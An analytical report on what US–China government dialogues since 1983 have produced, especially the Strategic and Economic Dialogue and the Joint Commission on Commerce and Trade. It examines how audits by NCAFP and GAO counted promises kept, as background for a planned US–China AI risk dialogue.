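# What US–China dialogues outside artificial intelligence have delivered, and what that suggests for an AI risk channel

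## The dialogues and what counts as a result

Since 1983, the United States and China have held standing dialogues, in which officials of both governments meet on a regular schedule to discuss one or more subjects. These have included trade, finance, cyber intrusion, climate, drugs, human rights, and the safety of ships and aircraft that operate close together. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to add artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that will meet by November.

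Four decades of earlier dialogues offer some evidence of what bodies of this kind tend to produce and how often they survive, but people who have studied the same dialogue disagree about what it achieved, partly because they count different things. Daniel Jasper of the American Friends Service Committee, who co-led an audit of the largest dialogue, writes in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021) that China kept "the vast majority" of its commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), a briefing for the US Congress, relays the complaint that the lists of agreed items often repeated items from earlier rounds. Both can be true, because a commitment such as a promise to meet again is easy to keep and to repeat.

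### The main dialogues since 1983

Where the last column gives only a start or a single meeting, the dialogue's later history comes in its own section.

| Dialogue | Subject | Lead agencies (US; China) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | Trade barriers | Commerce, later with the Trade Representative; commerce minister, later a vice premier | 1983–2016 |
| Defense Consultative Talks | Defence policy | Defense Department; People's Liberation Army (PLA) | From 1997 |
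| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement talks | Safety at sea and in the air | Indo-Pacific Command; PLA naval and air forces | From 1998 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Yearly plan of military exchanges | Defense Department; PLA | From 2006 |
| Strategic Economic Dialogue | Long-term economic issues | Treasury; a vice premier | 2006–2008 |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Economic and security issues | Treasury and State; a vice premier and a state councilor | 2009–2016 |
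| Strategic Security Dialogue | Sensitive security issues | State, with Defense; Foreign Ministry, with the PLA | From 2011 |
| Human rights dialogue | Human rights | State; Foreign Ministry | 18th round in 2013 |
| Cyber working group | Cyber intrusion | State; Foreign Ministry | First met 2013 |
| Climate working groups | Emissions | The two governments' climate envoys | From 2013, renewed 2023 |
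| Comprehensive Economic Dialogue | Trade and investment | Treasury and Commerce; a vice premier | First met 2017 |
| Economic and financial working groups | Economic policy, finance | Treasury; Ministry of Finance | From 2023 |
| Counternarcotics working group | Fentanyl and its ingredients | White House; Ministry of Public Security | Agreed 2023 |
| Economic track | Tariffs, export controls | Treasury; a vice premier | From 2025 |
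| Political track | Foreign policy | State; China's top diplomat | From 2025 |
| Boards of trade and investment | Tariff cuts, Chinese investment | Few details at launch | Agreed May 2026 |
| AI dialogue and AI incident channel | AI risks and benefits | Agreed during Xi's state visit | Agreed September 2026 |

This is a selection of the dialogues. In 2013 the Chinese government and state media referred to "over 90" dialogues and consultations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations*, and the US government had published no complete list. Some were very small. In The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*, Susan Thornton, a retired US diplomat who worked on several rounds and later oversaw the audit, recalls a discussion of how to set up national parks.

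The economic forums grew and then shrank. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary who started the Strategic Economic Dialogue, thought that dealings with China had deteriorated into "perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges", often with ministries that lacked the authority to change anything. He responded by bringing cabinet members from both sides together. In 2009 the Obama administration merged that forum with a separate security dialogue, which had met below cabinet level, and called the result the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Thornton attributes the merger to Washington's hope that Chinese officials, who cared more about the economic talks, would take security more seriously if both subjects were discussed in the same forum.

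The first Trump administration opened a Comprehensive Economic Dialogue after a 100-day plan on trade (Walters, 2017, *The U.S.–China Economic Relationship*). The Biden administration set up economic and financial groups, whose launch Hussein (2023) reported in *Janet Yellen reveals a China/U.S. working group to ease tensions*. These groups met at vice-minister level, and The Japan Times (2023) called the framework "notably less extensive" than its predecessors. The two governments agreed to set up more than a dozen groups and dialogues in 2023, according to *US and China Preparing for Commercial Issues Working Group*, from the business council USCBC. Since October 2025, two pairs of senior officials have conducted most of the dialogue, Scott Bessent with He Lifeng on economics and Marco Rubio with Wang Yi on politics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).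 The boards of trade and investment followed in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) noted that the leaders had explained little about how these would differ from existing trade dialogues.

Military talks are separate from the economic forums and older than most of them. The two defence establishments first held the Defense Consultative Talks in 1997 and resumed them in 2002, according to a report on the USC U.S.-China Institute's site. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* dates the maritime safety talks to 1998 and the policy talks to 2006.

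### How a round works

The two cabinet-level trade and economic forums are the best documented, largely because of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials did most of the work before the ministers met. According to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), the Joint Commission had 16 working groups of American and Chinese officials, some on an industry such as steel and others on an issue such as intellectual property. The intellectual property group met twice a year, while the steel group met four times between 2005 and the audit. From 2010, officials used a mid-year review to pick out priority promises from the previous round and propose results for the next.

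For the economic half of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the Treasury collected priorities from other US agencies and exchanged them with its Chinese counterparts. The two sides then negotiated the wording of a joint fact sheet, the public list of agreed items, and kept negotiating while the ministers met.

The ministers' meeting itself usually took two days. The Congressional Research Service counted about 400 Chinese officials who came to Washington for the June 2015 round, including 13 ministers and 40 vice ministers. For one round, Thornton's colleagues curtained off small rooms in the atrium of the Reagan Building to fit everyone in. Jasper told The China Project that some of the principals remembered having only a few minutes each to speak, so it seems unlikely that they settled much in the room.

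Defenders of the format value it for helping officials get past obstacles. Jasper says that when working-level officials got stuck, they passed the problem up to ministers, who gave it some attention. Senior Chinese officials then sent instructions back down, and the next working meeting went better. Thornton adds that the Chinese leadership's endorsement of a dialogue helped US officials get meetings. One US under secretary who wanted to discuss a conservation area in the Antarctic could not get a hearing in Beijing until the dialogue produced a meeting with the Chinese coast guard, which turned out to have a say in the matter. But a 2013 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that ceremony had begun to overwhelm substance.

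US agencies issued fact sheets after each meeting. The Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative issued those for the Joint Commission. For the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the State Department handled the strategic track, while the Treasury issued a joint fact sheet with China on the economic track and then a US-only one on the expected benefits for US workers and companies. US officials told GAO that these sheets contain the official commitments, so auditors start from them. But the sheets are hard to audit against because few commitments have completion dates. Only 17 percent of the Chinese commitments that GAO counted in the Joint Commission had one, as did 18 percent of those in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Treasury officials assumed that the Dialogue's undated commitments were due by the next annual meeting.

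### What each side wants from a round

American officials tended to arrive with a list of specific aims. A US text on one round, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, ties the dialogue to President Obama's goal of doubling exports in five years and to removing Chinese trade and investment barriers. Beijing Review (2010), by contrast, presented the May 2010 round as an exchange of views on "strategic and long-term issues". Thornton describes the same difference from the American side, saying that Chinese officials would rather agree on long-term goals and leave their staffs to fill in the details.

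Part of the reason is how the two governments work. At an event of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2021), Rorry Daniels, the audit's other leader, described the Chinese system as relatively top-down and the American one as bottom-up. A broad sentence that looks empty in Washington can be useful in Beijing, because a senior official can choose a priority within it and give ministries a mandate. American agencies each bring their own demands, and Thornton conceded that US negotiators struggle to rank them. Americans also often sought specific changes to Chinese regulations, whereas Chinese officials seldom asked for changes to American law. Thornton guessed that they had been told often enough that Congress writes the laws and that no dialogue could bind it.

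Most of this testimony comes from Americans who think the dialogue was worth having. A less generous reading is that signing broad goals commits a government to nothing. To tell which reading is right, we can check whether a Chinese ministry later issued an order, rule or budget that fits the broad goal. The Americans were also interested in the long term. Paulson wanted a process that would "address long-term concerns while delivering short-term results", and the 2013 think-tank study argued that the pursuit of short-term results was crowding out the long-term purpose.

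The design of the forum mattered as well as nationality. In the Joint Commission, where trade officials argued over particular barriers, 76 percent of the commitments GAO counted bound only China. In the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 75 percent of the trade and investment commitments were joint. GAO left out commitments made only by the United States, so its figures can't be used to compare how well the two governments kept their commitments.

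### Terms

In this report, an *output* is what a meeting issues, and an *outcome* is what then happens in the world. For example, a fact sheet promising licensed software in government offices is an output, while a rise in the number of licensed copies in those offices is an outcome. Officials and auditors have used the terms differently, calling the items in a fact sheet "outcomes".

A *commitment* is a stated promise by one or both governments, whether or not anyone can check that it was kept. At the 2011 Joint Commission, for instance, China agreed to publish its procedures for certain telecommunications licences by the end of that year. Other commitments are much harder to check, such as a promise to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region, which Daniels mentions.

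*Compliance* means doing what the text of a commitment says. If China published those licence procedures on 31 December 2011, it complied, even if no foreign firm ever obtained a licence.

The *counterfactual effect* is the part of a result that would not have happened without the dialogue. For example, if talks led China to tighten its patent law in 2013, and it would otherwise have done so in 2015 for the sake of its own inventors, the effect is only the two years of earlier protection. Researchers can rarely observe this effect directly. Jasper admitted to The China Project that the audit could not prove causation, but argued that China's conduct after the dialogue ended indicates what would have happened without it. That evidence is weak because a tariff war and a pandemic began in the same years.

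A *suspension* is an announced halt by one side, such as China's halt to military talks in August 2022, which Pacific Forum describes. A *lapse* is an end without an announcement. For example, a working group has lapsed if it meets in March, sets no new date and never meets again. Writers use these words loosely. The South China Morning Post's *How have US-China talks failed and succeeded in recent years?* describes the Trump administration as suspending the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, but that wording doesn't establish that anyone announced a halt.

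A *base rate* is how often something happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. If 6 of 20 comparable dialogues had stopped within three years (the numbers are invented), the base rate of early collapse would be 30 percent. The set of past cases is the *reference class*, and the base rate can change a lot depending on which cases it includes. The table above leans towards dialogues prominent enough for outsiders to write about, and nobody has published what happened to all 90 or so. A broad annual forum may also be a poor guide to a small group with one subject.

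### Four levels of result

The sections that follow sort results into four levels.

1. *Words only.* The strategic-track list of 2012, in the text that "The World and Japan" Database (2012) preserves, notes that coming summits "provide further opportunities for high-level engagement".
2. *Contact or exchange between officials.* The same list records that the two sides held the second round of the Strategic Security Dialogue.
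3. *A checkable government act.* China's Supreme People's Court published an interpretation that made those who facilitate online infringement jointly liable, a step that US officials credited to Joint Commission commitments of 2010 and 2012.
4. *A measured change in the problem.* A fall in the number of pirated copies on sale would qualify, provided that somebody outside the two governments could repeat the count.

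The levels rank how far a result reaches into the world, which does not always match how much it is worth. The purpose of a warning line, for example, is contact. Daniels recalls that the United States once had only a fax number for telling China that two satellites might collide, and that officials later set up a real-time email link. The link counts only as contact, but it may prevent an accident. The top level is also the hardest to test. US agencies could give GAO only one example of a commitment with a commercial measure. It called for sales of legitimate goods that depend on intellectual property to rise in line with the two countries' standing as producers and consumers, but set no figure.

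A hypothetical promise shows how much the third and fourth levels can differ. A government promises to "publish, by the end of the year, a procedure by which foreign insurers may apply for a licence". On 29 December the ministry publishes a procedure that lists the required forms but sets no deadline for a decision. Forty insurers apply, and three years later all are still waiting. The government has fully complied, and an auditor can confirm this from the published document, but foreign insurers sell the same number of policies as before.

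China's offers to join the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, which opens government purchasing to foreign bidders, come close to a real case. In May 2010 China promised a revised offer by July, and submitted it. The US Trade Representative wanted it to cover local governments and more state-owned enterprises. In December 2010 China promised a second revision before the responsible committee's last meeting of 2011, and submitted that too. The United States again complained that it left out too many state-owned enterprises. China made a third promise in May 2012 and submitted a third offer that November. In 2013 it promised another. China had still not joined the agreement when GAO reported in February 2014.

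On the scale used here, the offers count as government acts, but nothing had yet changed for an American company hoping to sell to a Chinese ministry under the agreement. A simple count would score the first three promises as all kept. That count has some merit, because each round of American requests was more specific than the last, and hard negotiations can look like this for years before they succeed.

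## Counting promises kept: the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 2006–2016

Henry Paulson's Strategic Economic Dialogue met five times between December 2006 and December 2008. According to the Paulson Institute's *A Strategic Economic Engagement*, Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao launched it to manage both immediate tensions and the longer-term relationship. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States wanted China to speed up currency reform, give US firms more access than it had promised on joining the World Trade Organization, and build a social safety net that would encourage households to spend. It also objected to specific policies, such as China's restrictions on US beef.

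After a year, supporters could point mostly to procedural gains. In Scoop's *Broad U.S.-China Dialogue Advances Toward Long-Term Goals*, from December 2007, the economist Nicholas Lardy said that the dialogue allowed "much more serious, high-level consideration of big issues than ever before". Paulson claimed "substantial" progress in building trust and drawing up work plans. In June 2008 the two sides opened negotiations on a bilateral investment treaty, which would set rules for how each country treats the other's investors.

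The contacts became more valuable when the financial crisis broke. Some of the officials whom Daniel Jasper's team later interviewed called communication during the crisis absolutely critical, because each government could easily have misread the other's emergency measures. Susan Thornton, who was working on China at the State Department, told The China Project that the two governments coordinated almost daily, through the crisis summits in Washington, London and Pittsburgh. It's hard to know how much the dialogue added, since Thornton says Washington was also coordinating with other countries. At the least, American officials already knew Wang Qishan, the vice premier who had been China's point person in Paulson's forum and stayed on in the new one.

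Hu and Barack Obama agreed on that new forum, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, in April 2009. The Council of American Ambassadors' article *The China-United States Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, published that autumn, says that relations had continued smoothly through the change of US president. In Washington, however, Treasury officials suspected the State Department of encroaching on their dialogue. Under the settlement, each department led its own track, and each president named his side's leaders as special representatives with authority to coordinate other agencies.

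The first round, in July 2009, brought 12 American cabinet officials and agency heads together with 15 Chinese ministers, vice ministers and agency heads. Its economic results were mostly statements of intent about recovery from the financial crisis. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner said the two sides had agreed to pursue "sustainable, balanced global growth" once recovery was in place. Later rounds produced longer and more detailed lists of results.

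### The 2021 audit

The two governments judged their own work generously. At the 2014 round, according to USC's *2014 U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, they "reviewed the successful implementation" of the previous year's strategic-track items. In 2021 two American non-profits, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) and the Quaker-run American Friends Service Committee, carried out a more demanding review of the fact sheets for 2010 to 2016 to find out what had become of each item.

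Rorry Daniels explained the method to The China Project. The team collected more than 900 items and divided them among six researchers, about 150 each. The researchers first decided whether each item contained a commitment, and then whether it was measurable. Next they searched public sources for a regulation, signed agreement or figures that would show what had happened. Where public sources were not enough, the team interviewed people who had worked on the dialogue, mostly working-level officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and other US agencies. The interviews also covered benefits that no fact sheet would list, such as knowing whom to call.

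The results fill two spreadsheets, one for each track. NCAFP's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases* has separate columns for whether a commitment was measurable, whether the team could verify it, and how much progress the governments had made. Scoring progress involves judgement. In July 2014, for example, the two governments said they intended to agree on the investment treaty's core issues and major articles by the end of the year. This promise is measurable because it names a date and a text, and anyone can verify that the governments missed the date. But negotiators were still exchanging offers in 2015, so a lenient scorer could call the promise "in progress" and a strict one could call it broken.

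The audit's best-known finding is Jasper's statement that China kept "the vast majority" of its commitments. NCAFP's *Engagement Revisited* (2021), the announcement containing this statement, gives no percentages. There are none on the page that introduces the dataset either, and Jasper, Daniels and Thornton gave none in their long interview with The China Project. Without published shares for promises kept, broken and unverifiable, "the vast majority" is a judgement by people who had read the evidence. It may well be right, but readers cannot tell from it how the team treated the many commitments that Daniels said it could not check.

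The total is also unclear. Daniels counted over 900 items, not all of which contained a commitment, while the announcement refers to "nearly 1,000 commitments". Both could be correct if some items contained several commitments, but calculating a share requires a single total.

A smaller audit, Development Reimagined's *Progress on the 2022 US-Africa Leaders' Summit Commitments* (2025), tracked what the United States promised African governments at a 2022 summit. It rated 44 percent of the commitments as fulfilled by January 2024 and 28 percent as in progress, and found no public record of progress on the other 28 percent. Depending on the measure, one could accurately report that the United States had kept 44 percent of its promises, that it had kept 61 percent of those with a public record of progress, or that it had made progress on 72 percent, the figure Development Reimagined leads with.

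The number of promises counted as kept also depends on the time allowed. The audit appeared in September 2021, so the promises it covered had had between five and eleven years to be fulfilled. Jasper defends the long window because some results took years to arrive, which is reasonable for a research programme or a change in the law. But few promises had a deadline, and a promise without one can stay "in progress" indefinitely. The G7 Research Group, which tracks promises by the leaders of seven rich democracies, allows much less time. Its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) checked 20 selected commitments against what each government did in the following 11 months.

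The G7 figures also offer a comparison that the 2021 audit lacked. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit at Évian, puts average compliance at 77 percent for 62 priority development commitments that leaders made between 1996 and 2024. The comparison is rough, because the G7 researchers pick out important promises and the G7 members are mostly allies. Still, governments seem to do most of what they sign at summits, whoever the partner is. If China kept most of its promises to the United States, that counts against the claim that Chinese promises are worthless, but it doesn't show that this dialogue worked better than others.

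Thornton was judging a dialogue she had helped to run, and most of the people her team interviewed had worked on it too. Both sponsors favour diplomacy on principle. The American Friends Service Committee states its aim as a world free of violence in its announcement, *Researchers find engagement with China yielded significant benefits to the United States* (2021), and NCAFP describes itself as dedicated to resolving conflicts that threaten US interests. Jasper used the announcement to call for the dialogue's revival. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and the team published its dataset and invited corrections backed by credible sources. But it is a reason to trust the entries that cite a regulation or a signed text more than the overall verdict.

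The fact sheets also gave every item equal weight, so a promise to hold another meeting counts as much as a promise to rewrite financial regulation. Daniels said the equal weighting made the dialogue especially hard to evaluate, and proposed that future lists separate statements of principle from new projects and signed agreements. A promise made five times can also count as five successes. The researchers' examples are therefore more informative than any total.

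### What became of particular promises

After the financial crisis, both governments promised new rules for over-the-counter derivatives, financial contracts that two parties agree privately instead of trading on an exchange. Responsible Statecraft's *The evidence is in* (2021), which uses the audit to argue that dialogue with China works, reports that both sides followed through. Jasper recalled these commitments as some of the most specific in the set. They are government acts that anyone can check. It is unclear how much the dialogue contributed, because the G20 group of large economies had already agreed on similar reforms at its Pittsburgh summit in September 2009.

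The reactor conversions may have been worth more. Some nuclear reactors use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons. Daniels says that the United States and China worked together to convert such reactors to low-enriched uranium, first in China and then in other countries, mostly in Africa. Each conversion would be a physical change that reduces weapons-usable material in circulation, so this example could reach the top level of the scale. But Daniels gives no number of reactors or quantity of uranium. Until figures from an independent body support the claim, it is safer to treat it as a government act, reported by a researcher who thinks the dialogue was worthwhile.

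Cooperation against Ebola had a longer history. American and Chinese health officials had worked together since the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, including on avian flu. By Daniels's account, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at one point had up to ten staff in Beijing, with perhaps 50 local employees. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, the Americans contributed technical expertise and the Chinese contributed resources and set up containment centres. This joint operation went well beyond an exchange of views, but other countries and the affected governments also fought the epidemic, and nobody has isolated the effect of the US–China work.

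American law hindered some of this work. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 barred the US aid agency from cooperating with countries it described as part of a communist conspiracy. Jasper had heard of health trainings in Africa that the two governments had agreed to host together, where the Americans had to make the Chinese officials leave the room before the training began.

As a next step, the two governments agreed in 2016 to put resources into an African centre for disease control, the Africa CDC. The joint effort failed when the United States withdrew early in the first Trump administration over concerns about what China would do with Africans' health data. China still broke ground on the building. Judged only on compliance, China kept this promise and the United States did not. Jasper's headline figure covers only China's promises, although the team examined commitments by both governments.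 This case shows why a matching figure for the United States would be useful.

Jasper said that the last rounds produced specific commitments about steel production capacity. He did not say how much capacity anyone closed as a result.

The investment treaty is the clearest failure. The two governments launched talks in June 2008, but these went on hold until the United States finished a new model treaty in 2012. At the July 2013 round of the dialogue, China made a real concession by agreeing to treat American investors no worse than its own at every stage of an investment, except in sectors it would name on a "negative list". In July 2014 the two governments promised to settle the core issues by December, but the negotiators missed that deadline. The negotiators exchanged their first negative lists in June 2015, at the nineteenth session of talks. At that month's round of the dialogue, the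 governments promised to exchange better lists by early September, but they never concluded the treaty.

American investors never got the protections that the talks were meant to secure, even though an auditor could mark several of the two sides' promises as kept and only one as broken. China had promised to negotiate on the basis of a negative list, and it submitted one. The two sides had also promised to start work on the lists in 2015, and they did.

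The table below gives further examples. Most come from Daniels and Jasper, and the one on cyber theft comes from the Congressional Research Service.

| Promise or request | What followed | Level of result |
|---|---|---|
| China to raise domestic consumption | A rise of about six percentage points, by Jasper's figure | Measured change, cause uncertain |
| China to build on its 2008 anti-monopoly law | A regulator with stronger powers, after the dialogue had ended | Government act |
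| US request that China mediate in South Sudan | China took an active part, and did more than expected | Government act |
| US request for more Chinese peacekeeping | China eventually contributed more | Government act |
| Cooperation on Afghanistan | Joint training for Afghan diplomats, then for health workers | Government act |
| More air traffic between the two countries | Less progress than the US wanted, but a better grasp of China's obstacles | Contact |
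| US complaints about cyber theft, June 2015 | No specific Chinese commitment at that round | Words only |

### Four criticisms and the replies

Daniels sorted the case against the dialogue into four criticisms, and the audit deals with some of them much better than others.

One criticism is that it was never a true dialogue, because Chinese negotiators had no authority to improvise and nobody could settle anything in the room. Defenders largely agree about the ministers' meetings, but point to the contact between officials during the rest of the year. Nathan Sheets, a Treasury under secretary at the time, called the dialogue "not an event, but rather a mechanism" that relied on daily contact. In Daniels's best example, American negotiators assumed they knew why China was holding back on more flights, then learned from their counterparts that the Chinese saw the obstacles differently. She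 adds that in a crisis, American officials often knew the right person to call and what that person cared about. Thornton credits relationships from the dialogue with making the 2015 cyber agreement possible, even though the June 2015 round had produced nothing on the subject.

This reply is fairly persuasive. Working-level officials are well placed to say whether they knew their counterparts, and an email link for warning of satellite collisions is hard to dismiss as talk. But Daniels named only American agencies when she described the interviews. An account from the Chinese officials on those calls would help show whether they found the contacts equally useful.

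The complaint that the dialogue was too broad is more widely shared. One official told the team that if the United States prioritises everything, it prioritises nothing. Almost everyone the team interviewed raised the need for a way to end sub-dialogues that had outlived their purpose. The 2013 think-tank study cited by the Congressional Research Service went further and argued that the routine had become so unwieldy that it undermined the work of individual agencies. In the dialogue's defence, Thornton explains that it grew because new global problems kept bringing in cabinet secretaries who wanted to deal directly with their Chinese counterparts. The breadth also created some opportunities, as with the Antarctic conservation area. Those are good reasons to add a subject, but they don't explain why it was so hard to drop one. The researchers themselves recommend regular reviews, which would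 probably narrow the agenda.

The third criticism, that the dialogue was unnecessary because China promised only what it already meant to do, is the hardest to answer. A high rate of kept promises can't refute it, because we would expect the same result if each government had simply offered its existing plans. The American promises have the same problem. Jasper mentioned health-care reform as one way the United States pursued its promise of long-term fiscal sustainability, but Congress passed that reform after a bitter domestic fight, and it would be odd to credit a dialogue with China. We should likewise hesitate to credit the dialogue with a rise in Chinese consumption or a stronger competition regulator, since China had its own reasons to want both.

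Jasper replies that even if China was going to change its rules anyway, American officials influenced how it did so, because China became more open about regulatory changes and shared drafts of its laws. This is plausible, and someone could test it by comparing the drafts with the final texts and with the comments the Americans submitted. They could start with the June 2015 round, where China promised to take account of foreign comments on draft technology rules for banks and to make sure the rules did not discriminate against foreign firms.

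Better evidence against this criticism comes from cases where one government acted on the other's request, or where neither could have done the job alone. China's mediation in South Sudan is an example of the first, if Daniels is right that Washington asked for it and got more than it expected. The joint training of Afghan diplomats is an example of the second. Even in these cases, the two governments might have managed through their embassies, so the dialogue may only have made cooperation quicker or more likely. A stronger test, which the audit did not attempt, would take the plans that Chinese ministries had published before a round and compare the items that went into the fact sheet with similar ones that did not. If the listed items moved no faster than the others, the critics would have a strong case.

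The last criticism is that engagement helped a rival grow stronger. On this view, a well-run dialogue with many kept promises could make things worse, because successful cooperation added to China's power and gave its system an American endorsement. Daniels replies that this is an objection to the whole policy of engagement, not to this dialogue in particular. She has a point, since no fact sheet could settle it. But by its own description the audit covers only the benefits, so it can't show that they outweighed the costs.

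The wider debate over engagement has continued. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that engagement failed. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* rejects his conclusion but accepts some of his points, including that the Communist Party's drive for wealth and power long predates Xi Jinping. In *What Happened to "Engagement" with China?*, Davis (2025) reviews a book by David Shambaugh, describes it as an autopsy of the policy, and asks whether engagement is really dead.

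NCAFP, which sponsored the audit, has since moved somewhat away from calls for revival. In its *US China Report 2026* (2026), American and Chinese conference participants judge the relationship too complex and competitive for a return to engagement, but warn that unmanaged rivalry is becoming more damaging. The recommendations are narrower than the old fact sheets. They prioritize achievable agreements on trade and fentanyl enforcement, and call for more cooperation on AI safety and crisis prevention.

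## Government audits of trade promises: the Joint Commission, 1983–2016

The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade ran for 33 years, more than three times as long as Paulson's dialogue and its successor combined. It dealt with narrower matters, mostly barriers that particular American industries faced in China. The US commerce secretary and China's commerce minister chaired it until 2003, when the two governments agreed to appoint more senior chairs, hoping to settle the most important disputes more effectively. From 2004 a Chinese vice premier chaired it with the commerce secretary and the US Trade Representative, whose office (USTR) negotiates American trade agreements. US officials kept adding working groups as the trade relationship changed.

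The commission did not meet after 2016. In 2017 Presidents Trump and Xi set up the Comprehensive Economic Dialogue. It appeared to take over the commission's trade work, according to GAO, although the Trade Representative had no defined role in it.

### What GAO counted

Supporters of dialogue carried out the 2021 audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, whereas GAO had no stake in defending dialogue. Three members of the House of Representatives had asked GAO what China had promised in the two cabinet-level forums and what had resulted from those promises.

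For its 2014 study, GAO reviewed the Joint Commission's fact sheets for 2004 to 2012 and the trade and investment items in the 2007 to 2013 fact sheets of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue and its predecessor. It identified 298 Chinese commitments, including those made jointly with the United States. The Joint Commission produced 184 of them, or about 20 a year, and the other two dialogues produced 114.

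Of the Joint Commission's 184 commitments, 110 concerned a specific industry, most often medicines and medical devices, agriculture or software. In the other dialogue, only 11 of 114 did. About a third of the Joint Commission's commitments dealt with intellectual property, and about a quarter with technical and regulatory barriers such as product testing. Some were very concrete, such as China's 2008 agreement to let seven American poultry plants resume exports immediately.

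The total of 298 depends heavily on how GAO counted, and GAO acknowledged that there was no single way to do it. Older fact sheets from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue combined several topics in one paragraph, and GAO's analysts split some of these paragraphs into separate commitments. If China made the same promise in three different years, they counted it three times. The total is therefore a fair measure of how much negotiators wrote down, but not of how many different things China agreed to do.

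Only 17 percent of the Joint Commission's commitments had a deadline. *Comments to USTR Regarding the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026), by the US technology think tank ITIF, cites this figure as a sign that most of the commitments were vague. But GAO did not sort commitments by vagueness, and a missing deadline is weak evidence of it. Commerce Department officials pointed out to GAO that a promise to treat foreign investors fairly is supposed to hold indefinitely.

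The lack of commercial measures is a more serious weakness. Some members of Congress and business representatives wanted the administration to judge promises by exports or sales where possible. They had good reason because, as a senior US official told GAO, China might remove one barrier and put up another. But agencies could name only one commitment tied to sales, which covered goods that depend on intellectual property. They said suitable figures were hard to find, and it was easier to confirm a new law than a general change of policy. In the 2020 Phase One agreement, the Trump administration tried fixed targets for Chinese purchases instead.

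### The test of ten software promises

GAO tested whether Congress or the public could find out if China had kept its promises, but did not investigate compliance itself. USTR had named nine annual reports, on subjects from telecommunications to food safety, as the public record of implementation. The auditors chose ten promises about replacing pirated software in government offices and state-owned enterprises. Nine came from the Joint Commission between 2008 and 2011, and one came from the other dialogue in 2011. The auditors searched all nine reports by keyword and read the relevant passages, but could not clearly establish what had happened with most of the ten promises.

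Even a promise with a deadline was hard to check. In 2011 China committed to finish replacing pirated software in provincial governments by mid-2012 and to publish the results of its software audits. USTR wrote in its 2013 report on foreign trade barriers that it could not verify completion because China had published too little. A month later, USTR wrote in its intellectual property report that China had completed the programme. GAO could not tell whether China had failed to finish the work or only failed to publish the results.

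The auditors also found that USTR had not reported on the implementation of two other promises. In 2010 China promised that its state-owned enterprises would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds, and in 2011 it promised to develop technical standards for smart electricity grids openly.

These results measure failures in American reporting and can't be used as a failure rate for China's promises. US officials may have known more than they published. One Commerce Department official kept a spreadsheet of what China had done about each year's promises, but it was only for that official's own use and for briefings, and it did not represent the view of the department or the US government. The State Department kept a single tracking sheet for the strategic track of the other dialogue, so a shared record was possible.

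The trade agencies neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendation of clearer reporting, but they had objections. USTR said that its reports were already comprehensive, that not every promise deserved a mention, and that counting promises could mislead because some mattered much more than others. But it conceded that GAO had found some promises whose status USTR should have reported and hadn't. Commerce worried about the resources that more reporting would take. Officials also told GAO that publishing too much about an ongoing dispute could put the United States at a disadvantage in the talks.

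USTR was right about the counting, and GAO agreed that commitments differ in importance. USTR's concern about ongoing disputes was also reasonable, but it could have briefed Congress confidentially. The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why two public reports issued a month apart disagreed.

GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, based on fairly small changes. USTR brought the China material in its 2014 trade-barriers report into line with its other reports and added an update on one promise it had previously left out. It also named its annual report on China's compliance with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules as the comprehensive source, which was close to what it had originally told the auditors. As far as GAO's record of the follow-up shows, nobody published a list of each promise and its status while the Joint Commission was still meeting.

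### Promises that changed practice, and promises that dragged

The best-supported success concerns medical devices. In 2009 China promised to eliminate redundant rules on product recalls, and industry representatives in China later told US embassy officials that China had effectively done so. Their account is credible because their companies had to follow the rules and had little reason to give China undeserved credit. GAO gives no figure for what the change saved the companies, so on the scale used here it counts as a government act rather than a measured change.

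The evidence on counterfeit medicines is weaker. After promises in 2010 and 2011, American officials learned in working-group meetings that China had shut down websites selling fakes. That information came through official channels, and sellers can open new sites, so showing that the problem had shrunk would require a count of fakes on sale.

Some results began with an exchange of views. In 2009 the two governments held a programme for officials and companies on who should be legally liable for internet piracy. At the end of that year, the exchange was all the work had produced. The promises of 2010 and 2012 followed and, according to US officials, led to the Supreme People's Court's interpretation on online infringement. Commerce officials told GAO that such exchanges were often crucial to getting a policy commitment later. But an exchange that never produces a commitment looks the same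 in its first year, and GAO did not count how many exchanges produced none.

Pirated software took much longer. In 2004 China promised to extend an existing ban on pirated software to local governments, and in 2006 its promises began to cover state-owned enterprises. In 2010 it promised to set aside money for agencies to buy software and to set up systems to track it. In 2011 it promised stronger inspections, and in 2012 it confirmed that it required state-owned enterprises to use legitimate software. By 2013 the two forums had produced 22 software commitments.

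American negotiators may have learned from experience that a ban achieves little unless agencies have a budget for licences, and changed their requests accordingly. Or China may have used each new promise to delay carrying out the last one. Both could be partly true. The early promises had not solved the problem, since budgets and inspections were still needed six or seven years later.

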